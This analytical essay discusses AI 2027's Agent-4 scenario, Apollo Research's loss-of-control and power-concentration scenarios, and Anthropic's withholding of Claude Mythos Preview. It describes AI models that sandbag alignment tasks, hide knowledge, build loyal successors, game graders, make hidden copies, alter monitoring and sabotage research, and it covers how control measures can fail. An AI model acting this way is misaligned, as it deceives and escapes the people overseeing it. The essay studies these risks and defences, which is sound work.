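This weakens the idea that AI speeds up only the dangerous half of the research. But the experiment covers faults that public tests can measure, which are the ones OpenBrain's methods handle best. It gives little information about faults no one has thought to measure, or about an automated researcher whose goals conflict with the repair. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on an alignment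 task, far more than human researchers did, but also found ways to game their score. Someone therefore still has to check that a high score reflects real progress.

### Trust and the keys to the building

From June, OpenBrain increasingly asks Agent-3 for advice on strategy, including how to divide its resources and how to deal with the government. The staff are sceptical at first, but defer to Agent-3 more as it builds up a strong record on short-term decisions. People normally learn to trust an adviser this way, but the record is mainly evidence about decisions whose results arrive within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about whether to trust Agent-3's judgement of the next model, where a mistake might stay hidden for years. A model with bad intentions would also have a strong reason to give good advice in the meantime.

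By September Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity as well. Its copies watch the network for suspicious traffic and search constantly for weaknesses, which other copies then repair. OpenBrain chose Agent-4 because it is a better hacker than any human and China has already stolen one model. Giving the job to Agent-3 would make it easier for China to steal the next one.

The arrangement also means that staff who suspect Agent-4 have to rely on systems that Agent-4 defends. A company that suspected its human head of security would give someone else the records before investigating. OpenBrain could have kept the monitoring logs and the shutdown controls for Agent-4 on a separate system under Agent-3 and human staff, even while Agent-4 guarded everything else. This would have been a small sacrifice compared with giving up Agent-4's help altogether, and the scenario would be more convincing if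 someone at OpenBrain had proposed it.

### The case against Agent-4

In September, Agent-3 reports that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when OpenBrain adds random noise to them, although noise normally makes a model worse. One explanation is that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing those tasks badly and the noise interferes with this. Meanwhile *probes*, tools for detecting particular kinds of thought in a network's internal activity, keep indicating that Agent-4 is thinking about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about these subjects for its alignment research, but the probes also find them during unrelated work.

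The safety team has also deliberately built misaligned models to practise on, and its methods could not reliably detect or correct them. Agent-4's good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence that it is aligned, though the failures don't show that it is misaligned. The team circulates a memo and asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until the team knows more.

Executives and less worried researchers reply that the evidence is circumstantial. Probes and exercises in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour both give false alarms. They argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it inside secure data centres. DeepCent, China's leading AI company in the story, is only two months behind, and a pause might give it the lead.

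After the memo leaks in October, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears both sides. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

### Two endings, two votes apart

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, so two members changing their votes would reverse the decision.

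In the race ending, which *AI 2027* presents as the result of carrying on, OpenBrain adjusts its written rules for Agent-4 and retrains it a little. Agent-4 remains misaligned, but the probes and tests that raised the alarm no longer detect it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 learns what reassures the committee and provides it, and the committee gives it more freedom. The narrator puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone.

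In the alternative slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory through which half a million copies had been sharing their thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, making its alignment team about five times as large. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The researchers discover that Agent-4 had been hiding what it had learned about how AI systems work inside, and that it planned to use this knowledge to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

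Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English. It is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way, but staff can see any substantial plotting in its written thoughts. OpenBrain gives up some speed for this, since Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The researchers study Safer-1's reasoning, learn which kinds of training produce the aims they intended, and use this to build an aligned successor, Safer-2.

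The slowdown solves the checking problem only temporarily. By April 2028, almost half a million copies of Safer-4 are working at 40 times human speed, and people cannot keep up with them either. The argument that Safer-4 is safe seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it, and some of the safety team beg for more time but do not get it. This ending turns out well because the methods developed on the earlier, readable models happen to work. People had a few months when they could check those models' work themselves, and the outcome depends on how well they used that time.

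### Whether the committee chose reasonably

The narrator tells readers that Agent-4 is guilty, but the committee has only the memo and the replies. It is therefore unfair to judge the committee's decision by how each ending turns out.

The executives are right that the evidence falls short of proof. But the safety team's practice models had shown that OpenBrain's methods might never prove that a model was working against the company, even when it was. A committee that insisted on conclusive evidence could therefore have let a guilty Agent-4 continue. The noise result deserves more weight than the probe results. A faulty probe might raise alarms at random, but it would not explain why noise improved Agent-4's work on alignment and not on most other tasks.

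The committee could have conceded a lot to the executives and still had good reason to accept a delay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose it initially put the chance that Agent-4 was secretly working against the company at 10%. If the warning signs were three times as likely from a model that was doing so as from one that wasn't, that chance would rise to 25%. If false alarms were common enough that the signs were only one and a half times as likely, it would still be about 14%. Most people would accept a month's delay to investigate a one-in-seven chance that the system running their security was working against them.

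The executives' weakest claim is that Agent-4 was under control anyway, because it relies on supervision by a less capable model and on security that Agent-4 itself provides. Their point about China is better, since OpenBrain does lose its lead in the slowdown ending, and DeepCent has caught up by December. OpenBrain recovers only because of a step the committee could not have counted on in October. The President uses emergency powers to buy up the computing power of five American rivals, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent.

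On balance, slowing down to investigate was the reasonable choice, rather than carrying on at almost full speed. The evidence did not yet justify scrapping Agent-4, but the slowdown committee did not have to decide that in October. Locking the shared memory and questioning isolated copies were limited steps that OpenBrain could have reversed if Agent-4 proved innocent. A real company would probably face a harder choice. A note in *AI 2027* calls it very plausible that nobody would catch such a model, in which case no committee would receive a memo about it.

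Both sides also treat China's pace as fixed. In August, before the dispute begins, China approaches American diplomats about an arms-control treaty, without success. In the race ending, China offers large concessions for a joint pause in November, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to refuse because they are winning. The two-month lead is a reason to keep going only if China does not pause too.

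Real AI staff have since argued for preparing that option. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, report that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Critics reply that the United States could not verify whether China was slowing down too. AI Futures Project never meant its slowdown ending as a recommendation, and its own advice goes further. The group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making AI companies disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

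## Loss of control and concentrated power in Apollo Research's scenarios

A safety test before public release would not have caught Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain never releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this point about AI models in general three months before the scenario appeared. At the time, many AI companies' safety policies focused on testing models before public release, as did outside testers, including METR.

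Testing for safety before sale makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers. Car makers run crash tests, and toy makers check for choking hazards. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company.

### Harms before release

One danger is that someone could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and run the model without the company's safeguards. This danger is harder to remove than the others. A company can withdraw a model from its customers or staff, but someone can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

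Employees might also misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubts that society wants a few people to decide in secret how to use such a system. The model itself might act on aims its developers never intended. It could sabotage research, copy itself to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of this could happen during training.

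METR's argument about timing is hard to dispute, since a test in June cannot prevent sabotage in March, but it does not establish how likely any of these harms are. Earlier testing would also help with some harms more than others. A test can show that a model is worth stealing and what an employee could do with it, but preventing theft requires better security, and the test cannot show what the employee will do. METR therefore also wants companies to secure their models before building stronger ones, monitor internal use, publish how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and protect whistleblowers. It still considers tests before release necessary.

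### The evidence that companies keep models inside

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues turned this concern into detailed scenarios. They expected companies to use a growing number of models only internally, possibly for the models' whole lives. As evidence, they cited the delays to GPT-4 and Voice Engine and three other cases. An Anthropic employee had told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta had used TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool, only on its own platforms, Instagram and Facebook. The company Safe Superintelligence planned to make a single product, a safe superintelligence, which implies that the public would never get the models leading up to it.

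None of these companies had permanently withheld a leading general-purpose model. Meta's tool performed a single task, Safe Superintelligence had only announced an intention, and the other companies had delayed releases. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence.

Apollo Research relied more on two incentives, the value of automated researchers and the hope of winning the whole market. With AI, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and the income from selling access to its models might seem small compared with the value of that research.

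Apollo Research's use of the phrase "winner takes all" is less convincing, because it covers both a market that favours one dominant company and a race to reach AGI first. Apollo cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. Such costs favour one dominant company, but that company wins by serving as many customers as it can, which is a reason to release a model. Withholding the model makes sense only if reaching AGI first is worth more than the market the company gives up. Some executives may believe it is, but GPT-4's costs are not evidence for that belief.

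### A model that works on its successors

The loss-of-control scenario starts with a model that speeds up AI research. Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed with a calculation. They take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that the same performance needs a third of the computing power to train. They then suppose that the model triples this rate, raising the yearly gain from 3 to 9. If *t* is the time in years, the company reaches an ordinary year's gain when

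9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½

The company makes an ordinary year's progress in six months, which is less dramatic than "triples" suggests. Its ninefold yearly gain would ordinarily take two years (3 × 3 = 9), so it is moving at twice its usual speed, a progress multiplier of 2 in the terms of *AI 2027*. At three times the usual speed, the yearly gain would be 3³ = 27, and a year's progress would take four months.

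Even a doubling in the speed of development would put pressure on safety checks. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and needs two months to test it. Staff then have four months with the tested model before the next one arrives. At double speed they have one month, and at triple speed the next model arrives just as testing ends. Stix and colleagues expect the company to switch to each new model as soon as it can because the new one does better research, so each switch could speed up the next.

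The danger is much greater if one of these models is *scheming*, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Apollo Research's scenario, developers give a model the broad mission of improving AI research. It does well at first, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so they give it harder projects, more computing power and more freedom.

Ethics reviews then delay the model's experiments, lawyers raise objections, and some people try to change its goal. Getting around a rule or securing extra resources helps the model complete its tasks, so training reinforces these habits. It also learns to protect its goal from interference, without needing to hate anyone or fear death. These behaviors are examples of *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding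 shutdown, because these are useful for almost any goal.

Eventually, the AI starts to secure its position. It might make hidden copies of itself, take over administrator accounts in the data centres, alter the monitoring software, or sabotage research that could expose it or its successors. By the time people notice, millions of copies may be working in thousands of places across the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

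In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team has grounds to suspect Agent-4 soon after training it, whereas the model in Apollo's scenario develops its worst tendencies while the company is using it internally. A test before internal use could find nothing wrong because those tendencies would not have developed yet, so the company would have to keep monitoring the model afterwards.

The scenario also depends on the company training the model on its own successes. If the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, a trick it used once would not persist unless the company stored it in the model's memory or trained a successor on a record of it. Staff could therefore interrupt the process by checking which records of the model's work go into training. Stix and colleagues do not discuss this safeguard, and it would be hard to apply if the model prepared the training data.

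Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights. They call some of this scheming incompetent, and it happened in controlled settings. The experiments show that models can carry out the separate steps in these scenarios, but not that a model would do so over months inside a company.

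### A company that gains power unnoticed

In Apollo's other scenario, the danger comes from the people who control the models. The models do what they are told, so the scenario can happen without misalignment.

The scenario begins with an intelligence explosion driven almost entirely by better software. Outsiders have usually been able to follow AI progress partly through chip purchases and data centre construction, but these signs would be missing if a company's models improved rapidly on the chips it already had. The company could then have an AI workforce that it could copy at will and that could work around the clock, and it could outcompete human firms in almost any industry. Regulators would be too slow to keep up, and employees would lose the power to bargain or strike because the company would hardly need them.

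The company then acquires abilities that people associate with states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons. It might gain political power without anyone planning it. A government could come to rely on the company's models for strategic advice and operations, until the company had more influence over decisions than elected officials.

All of this probably could not go unnoticed. Although a company can hide a better model, it cannot easily hide that it is taking over industries, because customers, competitors and tax authorities would see the results. A government would also know that it was buying the advice. Outsiders might still miss the cause and how much more the company could do. The scenario is therefore more plausible as a short period of secrecy followed by a surprise than as a long secret rise to power. Even the short period requires research to speed up greatly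 without more chips, and the need to run experiments may limit that.

Stix and colleagues also describe a deliberate attempt to seize power. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may intend to abuse it from the start, or they may begin with harmless uses and gradually move toward abuse. The model writes persuasive messages, finds people's psychological weaknesses and plans complex operations, so the group needs few human helpers and leaves fewer records.

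One person with access to a model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before every request, might be able to steer it. Stix and colleagues mention reports in 2025 that someone had instructed Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. Grok 3 was a public product, and the instruction came out. Far fewer people could discover a similar instruction in a model that only a few executives used.

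### When good oversight makes a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses the danger of a few people having exclusive access to the best models. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems did the work instead, the plotters would need only those systems to obey them. Stix and colleagues draw on this research to describe how a coup might proceed. The plotters could use military AI systems that follow illegal orders or have hidden loyalties, hack into automated weapons, develop new weapons in secret, or paralyse the defenders before they can organise.

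The two accounts overlap but have different warning signs. Investigators looking for a plot could examine a model for hidden loyalties or search for unauthorised training, but they would find neither if a government had become dependent on a company through a series of legal contracts. Exclusive access matters in both cases, because rivals, officials and other employees with models of similar quality could use them to spot an attack and defend against it.

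Better oversight of a model could also make it easier for a company's leaders to concentrate power. If OpenBrain's leaders could understand everything Agent-4 did, correct its aims and stop it at any time, they would have solved the problem that leads to disaster in *AI 2027*. But they would also have hundreds of thousands of capable AI workers that never refused an order. A misaligned model might have been less reliable in helping them take power.

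A company can reduce the risk of theft and careless use by letting fewer people use a model, but then fewer people can notice what its leaders do with it. Even if the leaders oversee the model well, the public still needs someone to oversee the leaders. Stix and colleagues warn that limiting access to selected teams may reduce accountability, and that limiting it to the leadership leaves little or no meaningful oversight.

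Developers can resolve part of the conflict by training a model to refuse seriously illegal orders from anyone, including the chief executive, while still letting people switch it off or correct it. A model can refuse to help with a coup without resisting shutdown. But leaders who controlled the training could remove the refusal, so the company would have to require several independent people to approve any retraining.

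The two dangers can also reinforce each other. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in a comment that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. This risk is a good reason for a self-interested executive not to attempt a coup, but it is less likely to deter one who wrongly believes the model is loyal.

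### Five layers of defence

Stix and colleagues propose that companies use several measures together, because one may catch what another misses. The table compares how each might work against a misaligned model and against leaders who misuse an obedient one.

| Measure | Against a misaligned model | Against leaders who misuse an obedient model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before internal use | May reveal scheming, unless the model hides it | May reveal whether the model would help with a coup |
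| Rules on who may use a model and for what | Limit what it can reach | May concentrate access further if leaders write the rules |
| A testing team and an independent board | People outside the project can refuse permission | Help only if leaders cannot overrule or dismiss the board |
| Information for staff and government | Helps others prepare and recognise problems | Makes it harder to hide what the model can do |
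| Emergency plans and whistleblowing | Limit the damage from problems that others missed | Let staff report their own leaders |

Companies already have safety policies that name dangerous capabilities, known as *tripwires*, and the precautions each one triggers. Stix and colleagues would first extend these policies to internal use and add tests for scheming. After a worrying result, a company could limit how much critical code the model writes by itself, require two people to approve sensitive actions, or not use the model at all. Stix and colleagues also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model is able and willing to help someone seize power.

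The testing team would report to a board, which would decide whether staff may use the model. The board would then write the access rules before the team opened the model to anyone. It could also review use every day and receive automatic alerts when someone breaks the rules. These rules would cover AI users too. Stix and colleagues are most concerned that AI systems may become users of other AI systems, creating loops outside human control.

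Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, whom government officials might replace once the models become a matter of national security. They concede that a company could overrule or disband such a board, citing what happened to OpenAI's earlier board. This is a serious weakness, because the board matters most when it disagrees with the chief executive.

The number of layers can also give a false sense of security, because several of Apollo's layers depend on the same tests. The test results determine the access rules, the report to the board, the information for the government, and much of the *safety case*, a structured argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its particular use. A scheming model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities could weaken all of these at once. Five independent layers that each caught half of all dangerous models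 would miss only about 3% of them (0.5 to the fifth power), but layers that tend to fail together would miss more. Continuous monitoring and whistleblowers can still work when the tests have failed, so they are more valuable than their place at the end of the list suggests.

METR disagrees with Stix and colleagues about how much the public should know. METR argues that people have a right to understand what companies are developing so they can prepare and give their views, but accepts that some details should stay secret for security. Stix and colleagues would give detailed information to cleared staff and selected government agencies, but only a general outline to the public, partly to avoid intensifying the race between companies. Their approach is reasonable for details that would help a thief or a rival, but weaker against a coup, because the few officials who know about the model might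 be involved or might want the model for themselves.

### Precedents from other dangerous industries

Governments regulate many dangerous products long before anyone sells them. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the health department before it may possess certain pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus. It must also submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A company that wants to test a new pesticide before registering it for sale needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and must supply any suitable earlier results on its toxicity.

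The rules also limit what the developer may do after getting permission. A company testing a new chemical with a small group of customers must state the maximum amount it will make and the maximum number of people it will expose. Pilots may fly an experimental aircraft only for the approved purpose, and not over densely populated areas. Operators of test reactors need a construction permit and an operating licence, much like operators of commercial reactors.

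These examples show that a product can be the government's business before it goes on sale. They also support stronger measures than Stix and colleagues recommend. The laboratory and the pesticide maker need official permission in advance, whereas companies would adopt Apollo's measures themselves and apply them only when a model sets off a tripwire. Stix and colleagues leave government intervention for later work.

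The comparison is weaker for proving safety. A pesticide maker can measure how much of a substance harms a fish or a bee, but developers have no equally dependable test for scheming, and a model might behave differently because it recognises the test. A government could copy the permit system fairly easily, but it would have weaker evidence for deciding whether to grant a permit.

### If the gap stays small

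Apollo's scenarios become less likely if AI progress slows or if several companies advance together. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers both possibilities. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, vary by whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off and whether one actor dominates or many compete.

In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data. They train AI agents with automatic graders, but the agents learn to trick the graders instead of mastering the tasks. Investors become reluctant to pay for larger data centres. In 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, uses five times as much computing power as went into any earlier public model.

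In one ending, this brings only modest improvements. AI stocks fall sharply, and the surviving companies concentrate on useful products, while free alternatives keep prices low. The Centre for Future Generations does not discuss the gap between internal and public models here, but it would probably be small, because FrontierAI would have no extraordinary model to hide and would need customers.

In the other ending, FrontierAI's new model is a breakthrough, but rivals hire away the company's researchers and learn how they built it. Four months later, a company called OmniAI produces a comparable model and publishes the weights. It holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, and adds safeguards against harmful retraining. Outsiders quickly build their own version of the software. By December, a research group has broken the safeguards, and criminals are using uncensored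 copies to attack businesses and local governments.

That ending illustrates why a small gap is a poor measure of safety. Wide access makes it harder for one company to monopolize power, but it gives criminals the same tools. It also does little to prevent loss of control, because several companies with equally capable models could each have a misaligned one.

The slowdown in the Plateau scenario was supposed to be well under way by late 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to produce stronger models. The assumption of close competition has held up better, since AI Futures Project's graders put the leading American companies even closer together than FrontierAI and OmniAI. A company with so small a lead would have little time to build up secret power unless its research had sped up far more than its rivals' had.

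### The burden on ordinary research

Rules on internal use could slow down work that poses little danger. Researchers constantly change models to see what happens, and most of the resulting versions are useless or short-lived. If a team made 20 versions a week and each needed a three-day review, each week's versions would require 60 days of reviewing. The rules would also slow down safety researchers, who sometimes build misaligned models on purpose to learn how to detect them.

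Stix and colleagues try to limit the burden by covering only highly advanced models with broad abilities, and by requiring action only after a model sets off a tripwire. This would exempt most AI research, but it would not help much at a leading company, where researchers make many modified versions of the models that the rules cover. Exempting all modified versions would be risky, because staff can lose track of them and colleagues may reuse a faulty one without checking it.

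American chemical rules suggest a better compromise. A company that makes a small amount of a new substance solely for research does not have to notify the EPA, but it must assess the health risks from the information it has and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance. The exemption ends if the company makes more than the research reasonably requires or uses the substance for another commercial purpose.

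An AI company could draw a similar line based on what a model is allowed to do. A researcher who prompted an experimental version on an isolated computer would only have to record it and warn colleagues about known faults. The full review would begin when someone wanted to let that version write training code for the next model, or gave it access to the company's other systems.

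## Claude Mythos Preview and the reasons for holding back a model

When Stix and colleagues wrote their scenarios in 2025, they had no example of a leading general-purpose model that a company had permanently kept from the public. Anthropic came closer to providing one in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and published the test results. It declined to put the model on general sale, mainly because the model was too good at breaking into computers.

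### From first use by staff to public release

Anthropic had usually let staff use a new model as soon as its training results looked good enough. With Mythos Preview it waited another 24 hours, because the model seemed unusually capable and might do damage inside the company's systems. In that time, a small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February.

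The model's existence leaked in March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that more than 40 organisations would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own code and in open-source software. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, joined a programme called Project Glasswing. By early June Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

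On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Its filters pass risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Three days later Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. A US export-control directive had required the company to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

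| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff got Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 108 |
| 1 July | Both models return | 127 |

### What the count of days leaves out

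By this count, the gap lasted 105 days. Only staff and a few outside testers had the model for the first 42 days, and the partners also had it for the remaining 63.

The start and end dates of this count are both less certain than they look. Staff received an early version in February, and Anthropic changed its training several times afterwards. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, so Fable 5 is not Mythos Preview with filters added. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so a strict count for that model has no end date. Staff had presumably also been using the new model for a while before June, in which case the company was already ahead again when the public seemed to catch up.

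The public had Fable 5 for only three of the first 127 days, but the government's suspension caused the last 19 days of waiting, so those days are not evidence of whether Anthropic was willing to release the model.

Because of the filters, the gap also closed only for some people. Anthropic expected more than 95% of sessions to run without being diverted to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An accountant could therefore use nearly all of the new model's capabilities, while a security researcher without partner status often got Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept this division in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

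### How much better the withheld model was

In April Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then, and with two rival companies' models. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro test whether a model can fix problems in real software. GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge in many fields.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |
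|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | No score given | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% |
| US Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% |

There was hardly any gap between internal and public models in olympiad mathematics, although the 55-point difference there looks like the most dramatic result. Customers could already use GPT-5.4, which was only 2.4 points behind Mythos Preview. There was a real gap in software, where the best rival on SWE-bench Pro was 20 points behind.

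Percentages also compress differences near the top of a scale. The two Claude models are 13 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but Opus 4.6 fails 19 problems in 100 and Mythos Preview fails six. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, converted the scores into the length of task that a model completes half the time, and estimated an increase from 6 hours to 34. The participant warned that the figure could be far off, because nobody knows how close to 100% a perfect programmer could get on this test.

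Models may also have seen some of the answers during training, since SWE-bench takes its problems from public code. Anthropic looked for solutions that resembled the official ones too closely and removed the suspect problems, which made up 8% to 15% of each version of the test. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorisation explains little of the lead. The olympiad took place after the cutoff for the model's training data, which rules out memorised solutions, but the grading was less independent. Two of the three AI judges were Claude models, one of them Mythos Preview. Anthropic counted the lowest of the three scores, and the outside judge, Gemini, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

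None of these tests measures the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the model. In another test, the models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 1% of the time and Mythos Preview 72%, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The test left out several of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview mostly made only partial progress. It still did much better than Opus 4.6 at this task, a difference that an average over many benchmarks would largely hide.

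### Earlier and later delays

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote passable English. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, so it published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* notes that the feared harm never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were available by then. The engineer Chip Huyen pointed out at the time that others could easily reproduce the work.

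Huyen's objection applies to any withheld model, because a delay helps only until somebody else builds an equivalent. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that he expected others to do so within 6 to 18 months. Defenders in 2026 could use the delay to fix specific software flaws, whereas the public had no comparable way to prepare during OpenAI's nine-month delay with GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and 99% of them still had no fix when Anthropic announced the model.

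OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023, which was a more ordinary delay. Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 is a better precedent for withholding a model without announcing a danger. According to Understanding AI, the company sold its medium-sized Sonnet models that year while reportedly keeping the larger and more expensive Opus models for its own use. It later began releasing Opus models again, possibly because it had to compete with OpenAI's o3.

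OpenAI also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame. The next Astra model the public got was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. As with Mythos Preview, the public got a newer model instead of the one held back. A company can leave a particular model unreleased and still release a better one soon after, so a list of unreleased models is a poor guide to how far public models lag behind internal ones.

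### What a company gains by withholding

Even a company that cares only about profit may worry about how dangerous its model is, because an attack carried out with it could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Users might also cause damage by accident. Coding agents often run on a customer's own computer, where they can delete files, and Understanding AI suggests that a model with advanced hacking skills could do much more harm there than Opus 4.6.

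Scarce computing power was probably a second reason for Anthropic's decision. In a leaked draft of the announcement, Anthropic called the model very expensive to run. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it was already limiting use at busy times. Fable 5 was cheaper, at $10 and $50 according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, but Anthropic still planned to charge subscribers extra for it from 23 June until it had enough capacity.

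A company can also protect its research lead by keeping a model to itself. Rivals learn from every release, even if only that a certain ability is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, they reproduced the main ideas within months. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers, a method called *distillation*. Anthropic worries about this enough that Fable 5 has a filter against distillation, alongside its filters for hacking and for biology and chemistry.

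### What it gives up

The obvious loss from holding back a dangerous model is revenue, though selective access reduces that loss while still keeping the model away from most people. Partners pay for the model, and some organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios. But even 200 large customers are a small part of the market for a model that can write software, prepare accounts and answer everyday questions.

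Anthropic could impress investors and recruits by publishing the model's scores without releasing it, because they mostly need to know that the model exists. The software developer Simon Willison observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, although he thought the caution was justified in this case. A company that kept its model secret would lose these benefits, which is a modest reason to expect companies to announce their strongest models even when they do not sell them.

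A company has more to lose by withholding a model when its rivals' models are nearly as good. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores from many tests, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 to itself, the public would have lost little, but Anthropic might have lost many of its customers, who could have switched to a model almost as good. That model might also have been far cheaper, since OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its model beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

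### When internal use would pay better than sales

A company can use a model for research and sell it at the same time by running separate copies. Its usefulness for research is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold it. Withholding the model benefits the company only through what it adds, such as freeing chips that would otherwise serve customers, or giving staff a research tool that rivals cannot buy or copy.

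The trade-off is easier to see with three quantities. Let *L* be the profit that a company loses in a month by selling only its older models, *g* the extra lead over rivals, in months, that it gains from a month of withholding, and *v* the value of a month's lead. Leaving danger aside, withholding pays when

*g* × *v* > *L*

Suppose a company takes in $2.5 billion a month, as Anthropic did at its April rate. The other figures are invented. Without its new model, the company would lose a fifth of that income, or $500 million, but save $250 million by not running the model for those customers, so *L* is $250 million. If a month of withholding added three days to the company's lead (*g* = 0.1), a month's lead would have to be worth more than $2.5 billion for withholding to be worthwhile, or more than $500 million if it added 15 days (*g* = 0.5).

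In April 2026 *L* was probably low for Anthropic. The company already had more demand than its chips could serve, so it could use them to run older models for customers and lose mainly the extra money it might have charged for the new one. This is a special situation, and it ends when the company gets more chips or customers move to a better rival.

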